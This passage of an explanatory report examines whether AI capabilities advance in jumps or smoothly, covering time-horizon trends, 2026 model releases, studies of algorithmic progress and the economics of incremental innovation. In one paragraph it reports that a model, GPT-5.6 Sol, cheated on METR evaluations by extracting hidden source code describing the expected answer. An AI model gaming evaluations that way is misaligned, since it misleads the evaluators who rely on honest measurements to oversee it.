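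Because the gains from base models and reasoning multiply, either can keep the total horizon growing after the other has slowed. Suppose base models reach a horizon of 30 minutes and stop improving. If better reasoning then raises the multiplier from two to four to eight, the total horizon still climbs from one hour to four. The total alone would show an exponential trend and no sign that base models had stalled.

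Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 record-setting AI models. They found that base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after o1-preview appeared, and predicted that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026. After that, METR's trend keeps climbing, while their forecast levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

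They also prove a more general result for a simplified case, in which capability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Capability grows exponentially while all the curves are rising, grows more slowly as each one levels off, and eventually stops growing. The growth rate never rises unless a new technology enters the product, as reasoning does in the full model.

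The fit is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's because Ge and colleagues tested their curves on the same models they had used to draw them, a limitation they acknowledge. They present the result as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast. They also fitted a single S-curve without separating base models from reasoning. That curve matched the past data best of all, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

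Later results contradicted that simpler curve. An S-curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near that point could not rise much above four and a half hours. But METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the date on the paper, at about 12 hours. METR also objected to S-curves because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

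The two-part model lasted only slightly longer. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, in line with METR's original estimate of the trend, it would have reached about seven hours by July 2026, when the two forecasts were due to diverge. But METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. No slowdown had appeared by the autumn. The best ECI score in September was close to its existing trend, and METR's November results still showed exponential growth on some tasks.

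A few months is a short test, since an S-curve slows down gradually and adds the most hours per month at the inflection point. The broader argument, that existing methods will run out and only new ones can sustain exponential growth, is much harder to refute than the dates, because a defender could attribute almost any later gain to a new breakthrough. The argument is testable only if someone says in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

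*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, predicts a slowdown for another reason. Time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold before. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing power. Companies can increase a small budget item much faster than their whole budget, but only while the item remains small. The forecast period has another year left. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

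### How far ahead of trend were the models of 2026?

The releases most often called leaps in 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Their gains can be converted into months of progress using two trend lines. Record ECI scores rose almost linearly from April 2024 to November 2025, by about 16 points a year. METR estimated in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

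| Model | Measure | Result | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECI (outside estimate) | about 161 | on trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's version of the ECI | six months of progress in two | 4 months ahead |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 50% time horizon | at least 16 hours | 3 weeks behind, or better |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% time horizon | about 4 hours | 2 to 4 months ahead |
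| GPT-6 Astra | ECI | 166 | about 1 month behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | Time horizon without written reasoning | roughly 15 to 40 minutes | about 3 years ahead of a forecast |

The ECI figures are approximate. Older scores can shift as Epoch AI adds results, and a difference of a point or two means little.

Mythos Preview attracted attention mainly for its ability to hack into computer systems. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports an outside estimate of about 161 for its ECI score, which may be a little too high. The trend line for early April 2026 is also at about 161. But the gain was large for Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 150 in November 2025. The company made about eight months' progress in four and a half months. Most of the extra progress was catching up, because Opus 4.5 had been more than three months behind the trend line.

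On Anthropic's own version of the index, the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought about six months' worth of progress. Todd's best guess is that this version contains more coding and other long tasks, while gains in mathematics affect Epoch AI's version more. If so, Mythos Preview was ahead of trend in some kinds of work but on trend overall.

The time horizon should help settle the matter, because it concentrates on software. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview came 61 days later and has a horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 12 hours to 16 is 0.4 of a doubling, which takes 37 days at the recent rate, so at exactly 16 hours Mythos Preview would be about three weeks behind that rate. Todd inferred a horizon of around 40 hours from Anthropic's index, which would put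 the model three months ahead.

The starting point is no more certain. Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and at one doubling every 89 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take eleven months. He also warns that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. With an error that large, the estimates could easily hide a real jump of three months' worth of progress or show one that didn't happen.

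The length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time is easier to measure, because the tasks are shorter. Todd predicted that Mythos Preview would manage tasks of about six hours at that rate if it was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. According to Naam, it managed four hours, which is still a big improvement on about one hour for Opus 4.6. That increase is two doublings, which would normally take six months, and it puts Mythos Preview four months ahead of trend at this level of reliability. Measured against Todd's prediction, it fell about seven weeks short, for a lead of a little over two months.

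### A bigger model or a faster pace?

A larger training run could explain a lead of that size. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. A company that makes an unusually large investment in one model brings forward progress that it would otherwise have made later. It can't do this with every release, so the result is a level shift, and later models should fall back towards the old trend line. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are either this or a combination of chance and catching up.

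Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a more lasting acceleration. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that pace, the company would be about eleven months ahead of its old schedule, a bigger lead than Mythos Preview had on any measure in the table. The internal models stay on the steeper line, which does not fit a single step at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. The public models alone could fit that pattern, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

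METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain how long it lasted. METR attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam, however, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The speed-up was at one company that started behind its rivals, so the frontier as a whole may have sped up less.

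GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI but stayed close to the trend. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166, compared with 167 on the trend line for early September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra reached a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports uneven gains. Astra scored 74.1% on one coding test, against Sol's 72.7%. On a test of operating a computer, the score rose more, from 65.7% to 72.6%, and Astra took about half as long per task.

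Astra was about two years ahead of the slower trend from before April 2024. The lead built up over more than two years of faster progress, not in a single release, so people who watched only for dramatic launches could have missed it.

One narrower measure does suggest a step change. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without first writing out a chain of thought, the model can do tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had forecast that level for about the end of the decade, three years later. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks and there were few long tasks. The forecast may also have been too cautious. Still, an error in the method would have to be very large to account for the whole three-year gap. The gain barely shows in overall scores, probably because models can usually write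 out their reasoning if they need to. In the history of technology, too, jumps were much more common in single features than in overall performance.

It is harder to tell whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a jump. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, with a score of 65. First place shows that a model is ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't show whether the model is ahead of the trend. On the ECI, a model released in mid-November 2026 would need a score of about 170 to be on trend and about 186 to be a year ahead. Fable 5.2 also shared the top of the Artificial Analysis index with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and when two companies reach the same level at about the same time, a sudden advance by one of them is unlikely to be the reason.

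Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had equal scores on the index but were not equally useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, but Fable 5.2 came 17 percentage points closer. A customer who switched from GPT-6.2 Astra to Fable 5.2 might notice a jump that the index doesn't show.

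### When the test runs out

METR's tasks are now too short for the best models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the longest task in the suite takes a person only about 30 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results give a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. METR anticipated this and added longer tasks in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

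Longer tasks are expensive to add to a benchmark because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. If two specialists attempt every task, the work takes 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone tests a model. Each time the horizon doubles, measuring the next doubling costs about twice as much.

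Small decisions about the analysis also matter more near the limit. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and models may have seen them in training. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that excluding these tasks has little effect on most models' 50% horizons but shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to seven. METR thought the model's high scores on those tasks were probably legitimate. Even so, the difference equals about two months of progress, as long as the interval between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Errors in the human completion times could matter as much. One approach suggests that correcting them would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

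Models can also cheat on evaluations. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

Because of these problems, a model released since Mythos Preview could have doubled the record on METR's older suite without anyone being able to confirm it, and a slowdown would have been just as hard to see.

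### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

The dispute over jumps is older than reasoning models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no additions right, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The paper noted that strict scoring might be hiding gradual improvement. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of scoring explained most of the reported cases, and later studies disagree about whether any real thresholds remain.

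Strict scoring has a stronger effect on longer answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a 20-token answer counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, has a p²⁰ chance of getting the whole answer right. That chance is 12% when p is 0.90, 36% when p is 0.95, and 82% when p is 0.99, so a gain of nine percentage points per token makes a correct answer almost seven times as likely.

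The same compounding can produce a steady exponential trend in the time horizon. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, which shows that shrinking gains in the accuracy of single steps can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. If every step must succeed, a model that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With the same odds, it can complete 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Each time the error rate halves, the task can be about twice as long. The calculation is stricter than most real tasks, where a model can notice a mistake and go back, but it shows how the time horizon can double regularly without a series of breakthroughs.

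The jump from 12% to 82% is still real for a customer who needs all 20 steps to be right. Someone who tried a model at 12%, gave up, and came back a year later would find that it had suddenly started to work. A hacking attack often fails if any one of its steps does, which may partly explain why Mythos Preview seemed so dramatic in hacking even though its overall score was on trend. The developer can measure the accuracy of each step, so it has a better chance of seeing the change coming than the customer, who sees only whether whole jobs succeed or fail.

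## Do a few big ideas or many small ones explain AI's gains?

A steady rise in AI capability could come from hundreds of small improvements or from one large idea whose benefits arrive gradually. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by measuring how much less compute, or processing power, a language model needs because of better training methods.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Researchers usually measure an improvement in AI methods by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. A method that matches the old result with half the compute has a gain of 2.

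Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain from about 231 models that researchers had tested on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, or prediction error, from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain even if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants that set how quickly the error falls. Ho and colleagues assumed that the value of each parameter and each word of text grows by a fixed percentage every year. If a later model reached the same loss with fewer parameters or less text, they counted the difference as progress in methods.

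By this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive because their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. Developers also increased compute about a million-fold over the same period, which contributed more than better methods did.

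By this estimate, even the transformer, the most famous idea, contributed a fairly small share of the total gain. Google researchers introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it. Its gain was 7.2, or about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from other changes, including better training data, which the method could not separate from better algorithms.

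Later work has made the total less certain. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers with better methods may use more or less data than others, which would bias the estimate. In controlled experiments, extra data reduces the error much faster than in Ho and colleagues' fit, with an exponent of 0.37 instead of about 0.04. If bias explains the whole difference, the estimated annual rate of progress is nine times too high. Compute needs would then halve every six years, and the total gain would be about threefold. Whitfill offers this only as a first estimate and shows that the bias could also make the estimated rate too low.

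Other estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a gain of about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against being reassured when published figures agree. Three well-known estimates put the halving time at six to eight months, but two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running finished models.

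A tenfold efficiency gain each year is also hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At that rate, it would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet Ho notes that the two designs don't look very different.

### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the gains came from. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative. After each replacement, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

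Most changes made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87, came from normalising the signal before it enters each layer of the network instead of after it leaves. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies, gave 1.17. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

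If the improvements worked independently, their gains would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

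They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts wouldn't suit it. Swapping old parts into a modern car one at a time would therefore overstate how much each part's improvement contributed. Similarly, removing one component from a modern transformer may reduce performance by more than that component contributed to the overall gain.

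Gundlach and colleagues did not test every kind of improvement. Earlier studies suggest a gain of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, about 3 times from better data, and about 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total of about 76, and 22,000 is still about 290 times as large.

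### An advantage that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from the transformer itself, because its advantage depends on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts a transformer's error above 1.9 by 19%, but an LSTM's by only 14%.

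That small difference in exponents makes the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grow in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute budget, so the gain nearly doubles each time that budget rises tenfold. The gain was 7.9 at the loss used in the first experiments and 29 at a lower loss that takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves gives a gain of 77 at 2017 compute budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. The refinements made to transformers since 2017 had no such effect. A transformer without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

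The other improvement that grows with compute is a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model 5.4 times as large but the dataset only 1.9 times as large. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the change gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice.

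The reconstruction's total gain for 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. Counting doublings is the natural way to divide the credit because the gains multiply. The transformer's 352-fold gain accounts for 8.5 doublings, or 72%, and the better balance accounts for 1.9, or 16%. Together they make up 88%. All the other improvements, including mixture-of-experts designs, add the remaining 1.4 doublings.

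These shares come from a very long extrapolation. All the models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and a typical training budget in 2023 was roughly 100,000 times that of the biggest LSTM run. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, and another version of the same check gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two large ideas still account for most of the gain in every case, but better tuning of large LSTMs could narrow the gap that the calculation depends on.

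Readers of the paper disagree about how much it proves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. Ho finds the argument strong but not conclusive, because the relationship between compute and efficiency could change at larger scales. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests the paper may even understate the effect, citing two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

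### How one idea can produce a smooth trend

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.1 times a year, or tenfold about every 20 months. If the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase, this one invention from 2017 can keep delivering gains for years, and those gains would look like a steady stream of discoveries on a chart of efficiency. The transformer would then be a breakthrough that increased the rate of progress more than it produced an immediate jump.

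The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains larger and larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design and invents nothing new. Its methods appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they show a constant twofold gain, and so no improvement over time, when compared with an ordinary transformer.

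If this is right, algorithmic progress could stall when compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. If T then also rises to 20, capability jumps to 400. The better algorithm already existed, but it had no benefit without more training compute.

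Compute may also affect which ideas researchers notice. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea with large benefits at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so companies could overlook it. Forethought argues that good ideas become easier to recognise as compute budgets grow. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now clearly beat an LSTM.

### Is better data the larger cause?

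Gundlach and colleagues tested model designs but not training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment by Patel and Han that tested both. They trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tested, 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7.

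Here, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. The gain from data is also hard to credit to one invention. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that enough Reddit users had recommended. Later collections drew on far more of the web and used increasingly sophisticated filters, such as models trained to predict which text would be most useful.

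The balance between data and model design could be very different for a frontier model. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites a study which found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the training text at all. Many changes in model design matter because they keep large training runs stable and within memory, a benefit that hardly shows in a small experiment. If data matters less and design matters more as models grow, small experiments will overstate the role of data.

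### A record broken dozens of times

The NanoGPT speedrun is the best-documented case of progress through small changes. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, took 45 minutes. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors from May 2024 to March 2026. These records cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, though each reduced it by only about 4% on average.

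METR classified each record by the depth of its main idea. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as updating a software library or adjusting a setting, produced a combined speed-up of about 21 times. If the speed-ups from each category multiply, deeper ideas added a factor of only 1.5, and shallow and moderate ideas account for 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute almost exactly the same share to two large ideas.

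Most of the speed-up came from work that others had already done. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6-fold. Early contributors were largely catching up with published research, but from January 2025 onwards a third of the records used a new idea. The most influential invention, an optimiser called Muon, came much earlier, in the third record. Chinese developers later used it in the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

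*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. But the average gain per record has held steady since January 2025. In July 2026, METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and found no clear sign that the effort per record was rising.

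AI systems now set some of the records. Backlist (2026) includes a June report that a system from the AI developer Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.34, for a run 35 times as fast as the original. Such gains can take thousands of attempts. In a separate contest limited mainly to the optimiser, coding agents made about 10,000 training runs and reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

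Small improvements of this kind have helped make training much cheaper. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that matching GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. The cost fell 600-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of the drop, but many of the recent savings originated in the speedrun.

The speedrun fits the economist Robin Hanson's view that innovation comes mostly from small advances, but its rules favour that result. Contestants started with a transformer, so the largest idea was already in the baseline. They also train to a fixed loss, which leaves little room for ideas that help only at larger scales. The contest therefore records refinement after a breakthrough, like the years of improvement that followed each new process in oil refining. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, start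 with the LSTM, so they count the transformer's whole contribution as one step.

Even the 2017 transformer combined several recent techniques. Researchers had used its central mechanism, attention, in machine translation since 2014. The number of big ideas therefore depends partly on whether a successful combination counts as one idea or several.

### Is reasoning a third large idea?

The studies of training efficiency mostly leave out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. That reinforcement learning brought a modest jump in capability, followed by faster progress. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models had gained as much on difficult science and mathematics benchmarks, such as GPQA and MATH, as conventional models would from about ten times the compute. This estimated tenfold gain is larger than the 3.7-fold gain from balancing model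 size and training data, and similar to the transformer's advantage in small experiments.

However, the gain from reasoning isn't unusual for post-training. In a 2023 estimate listed by Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues found that individual techniques usually gave 5- to 30-fold gains. By that standard, reasoning is one of several fairly large ideas. Their gains probably overlap, as those of the transformer's components do, so three techniques that each give a 10-fold gain may not give a 1,000-fold gain together. Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, which a measure of training efficiency leaves out.

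Estimates of how fast post-training is improving overall are even weaker. Anthropic has suggested a gain of 3 a year, but only informally and without giving its reasons. Companies publish too little about their spending on post-training for outsiders to calculate a trend.

The case for ranking reasoning alongside the transformer would be stronger if its benefit also grew with compute. Forethought thinks this is likely, because reinforcement learning works by strengthening successful attempts, so a model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. Suppose a model tries a problem 100 times. If it has a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt, it will almost certainly produce some correct answers to learn from. If its chance is one in 10,000, it has only about a 1% chance of producing any. The same training method could therefore be useless for a small model and very effective for a large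 one. Forethought also cites studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the transformer changes with compute, but nobody has yet done the same for reasoning. If the gain from reasoning grows with compute, companies could keep making progress with the same idea for years, provided they keep increasing their budgets. If it doesn't, reasoning gave a one-off gain, and the faster progress since 2024 must have other causes. Ho points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than the benefits of scale do.

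## Why might markets favour incremental improvement?

Whether AI's gains come from a few large ideas or many small ones depends partly on what companies work on, and they tend to choose what pays. Economists and management scholars have given several reasons why refinement might pay better than searching for breakthroughs. Most of these arguments predate the AI industry, and each depends on assumptions about the market that may not always hold.

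### Profits that an invention would replace

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its current product, and an invention would raise its profit to 150. The monopolist gains only 50, because the new profit replaces the old one. A newcomer that used the invention to take over the market would gain the full 150. If the invention costs 80 to develop, only the newcomer has a reason to invest. Economists call this the replacement effect.

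The argument comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962), which studies inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. It compares a monopolist that no newcomer can challenge with an outside inventor who licenses the invention to many competing firms. The inventor charges a royalty on each unit, but can't push the price above the old cost of production, because firms would go back to the old method. This limit doesn't matter if the invention is drastic, meaning that it cuts costs so much that even a monopolist using the new method would choose a price below the old cost.

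The size of the invention matters. Suppose a product costs 80 to make, and the number of units customers buy is 120 minus the price. Competing firms sell 40 units at 80 each and make no profit, while a monopolist sells 20 units at 100 each and makes a profit of 400.

| New cost per unit | Outside inventor's gain | Monopolist's gain | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 80 | 41 | 39 | 1.95 |
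| 60 | 800 | 500 | 300 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 400 | 1.19 |

Only the last of these inventions is drastic. Arrow proved that the outside inventor always gains more than the monopolist, and that the difference grows with the size of the invention until it equals the monopolist's old profit, here 400. But the difference shrinks relative to the inventor's gain, so the monopolist's incentive is about half the inventor's for the trivial improvement and only 16% lower for the drastic one. The replacement effect weakens the incentive for inventions of every size, but proportionally most for small ones, so it alone is a poor reason to expect a monopolist to prefer small improvements.

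The effect favours refinement more clearly when an improvement fits only one firm's product. A change that works only in the monopolist's own factory or software is worth nothing to an outsider, who must instead offer something good enough to replace the whole product. In that case, the monopolist will refine its product, and any attempt to replace it will come from outsiders.

Arrow did tentatively find a bias against major inventions, but for another reason. When the cost falls to 60, the price stays at 80 and the inventor collects the entire benefit. When it falls to 20, the most profitable price is 70, and customers gain 450 that the inventor can't collect. An invention of this size that cost 2,700 to develop would be worth 2,950 to the inventor and customers together, but nobody would develop it for profit because the inventor would collect only 2,500.

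Incentives to innovate are more complicated for new products than for cheaper production methods, because a monopolist can sell the old product alongside the new one and charge different customers different prices. *Product Innovation Incentives* analyses a market where a monopolist selling both products gains more from the innovation than a newcomer competing against the old product would, which reverses Arrow's ranking. The monopolist has this advantage only if the new product is better and some customers still want the old one. An AI company that keeps selling last year's model at a lower price therefore loses less of its existing profit to its own new model than Arrow's monopolist would.

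### When a newcomer threatens the monopoly

Arrow's monopolist can ignore an invention and keep earning 100, because nobody else can enter the market. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist whose rival will get the invention if the monopolist doesn't. Their model resembles an auction, as Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). The firm that spends more on research is certain to win a patent that lasts forever.

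Suppose again that the monopolist would earn 150 with the invention. If the newcomer wins the patent instead, the two firms compete, and the monopolist earns 40 and the newcomer 60. The monopolist would now pay up to 110 for the patent, the difference between 150 and 40, while the newcomer would pay at most 60. The monopolist can outbid the newcomer because competition would reduce the total profit from 150 to 100.

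This advantage depends on the old technology still being worth something. If the invention is drastic, a successful newcomer earns 150 and the monopolist earns nothing. Both then have 150 at stake, so the monopolist has no reason to bid more than the newcomer.

Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, objected that research spending improves a firm's chances without guaranteeing success. In Reinganum's model the incumbent invests less than the challenger, and so wins the patent less than half the time. As a simplified example, suppose a monopolist earns 100, a drastic invention would earn either firm 150, and the newcomer has a 20% chance of making it. A monopolist that invents nothing can expect to earn 80, because it has an 80% chance of keeping its 100. Inventing first would therefore bring it an extra 70, while the newcomer would gain 150. The monopolist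 has less to gain as long as there is any chance that the newcomer will fail.

If an invention isn't drastic, the monopolist can instead have more to gain from inventing first than the newcomer does. The monopolist expects to earn 88 if it does nothing, because it keeps 40 even if the newcomer succeeds. Inventing first is then worth 62 to the monopolist and 60 to the newcomer, and the monopolist's advantage grows as entry becomes more likely. Gilbert accepts Reinganum's conclusion for drastic inventions, but says it is easy to construct examples with smaller inventions in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) likewise describes pre-emption as strongest when the innovation is not drastic.

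These economic models predict that a threatened monopolist will lead in moderate improvements, while newcomers will lead in "drastic" innovations, which make the old technology worthless. A step change in AI isn't necessarily drastic in this sense. An AI model could be two years ahead of the trend on a benchmark and still have to compete with cheaper models that do most customers' work well enough.

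Pre-emption also depends on how much competition an incumbent already faces. Gilbert cites a 1985 model by Vickers in which several similar firms compete, and a newcomer will bid more than any of them for a small enough cost saving because no single incumbent has a monopoly to defend. The argument that incumbents will dominate small improvements is therefore weaker in an industry with several strong competitors.

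Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out another hidden assumption, that the winner can't sell the patent. In the example, the patent is worth 60 to the newcomer and 110 to the monopolist, so a winning newcomer could sell it for a price in between. If such deals are possible, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and one firm still ends up with the whole market. A newcomer's reward for a breakthrough may then be that an established firm buys it. Gilbert notes in *Innovation Matters* (2020) that the prospect of such a sale is sometimes a start-up's strongest incentive. But an established firm that can't buy a start-up may compete with it directly, and that threat can deter newcomers.

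### Discoveries that rivals can use

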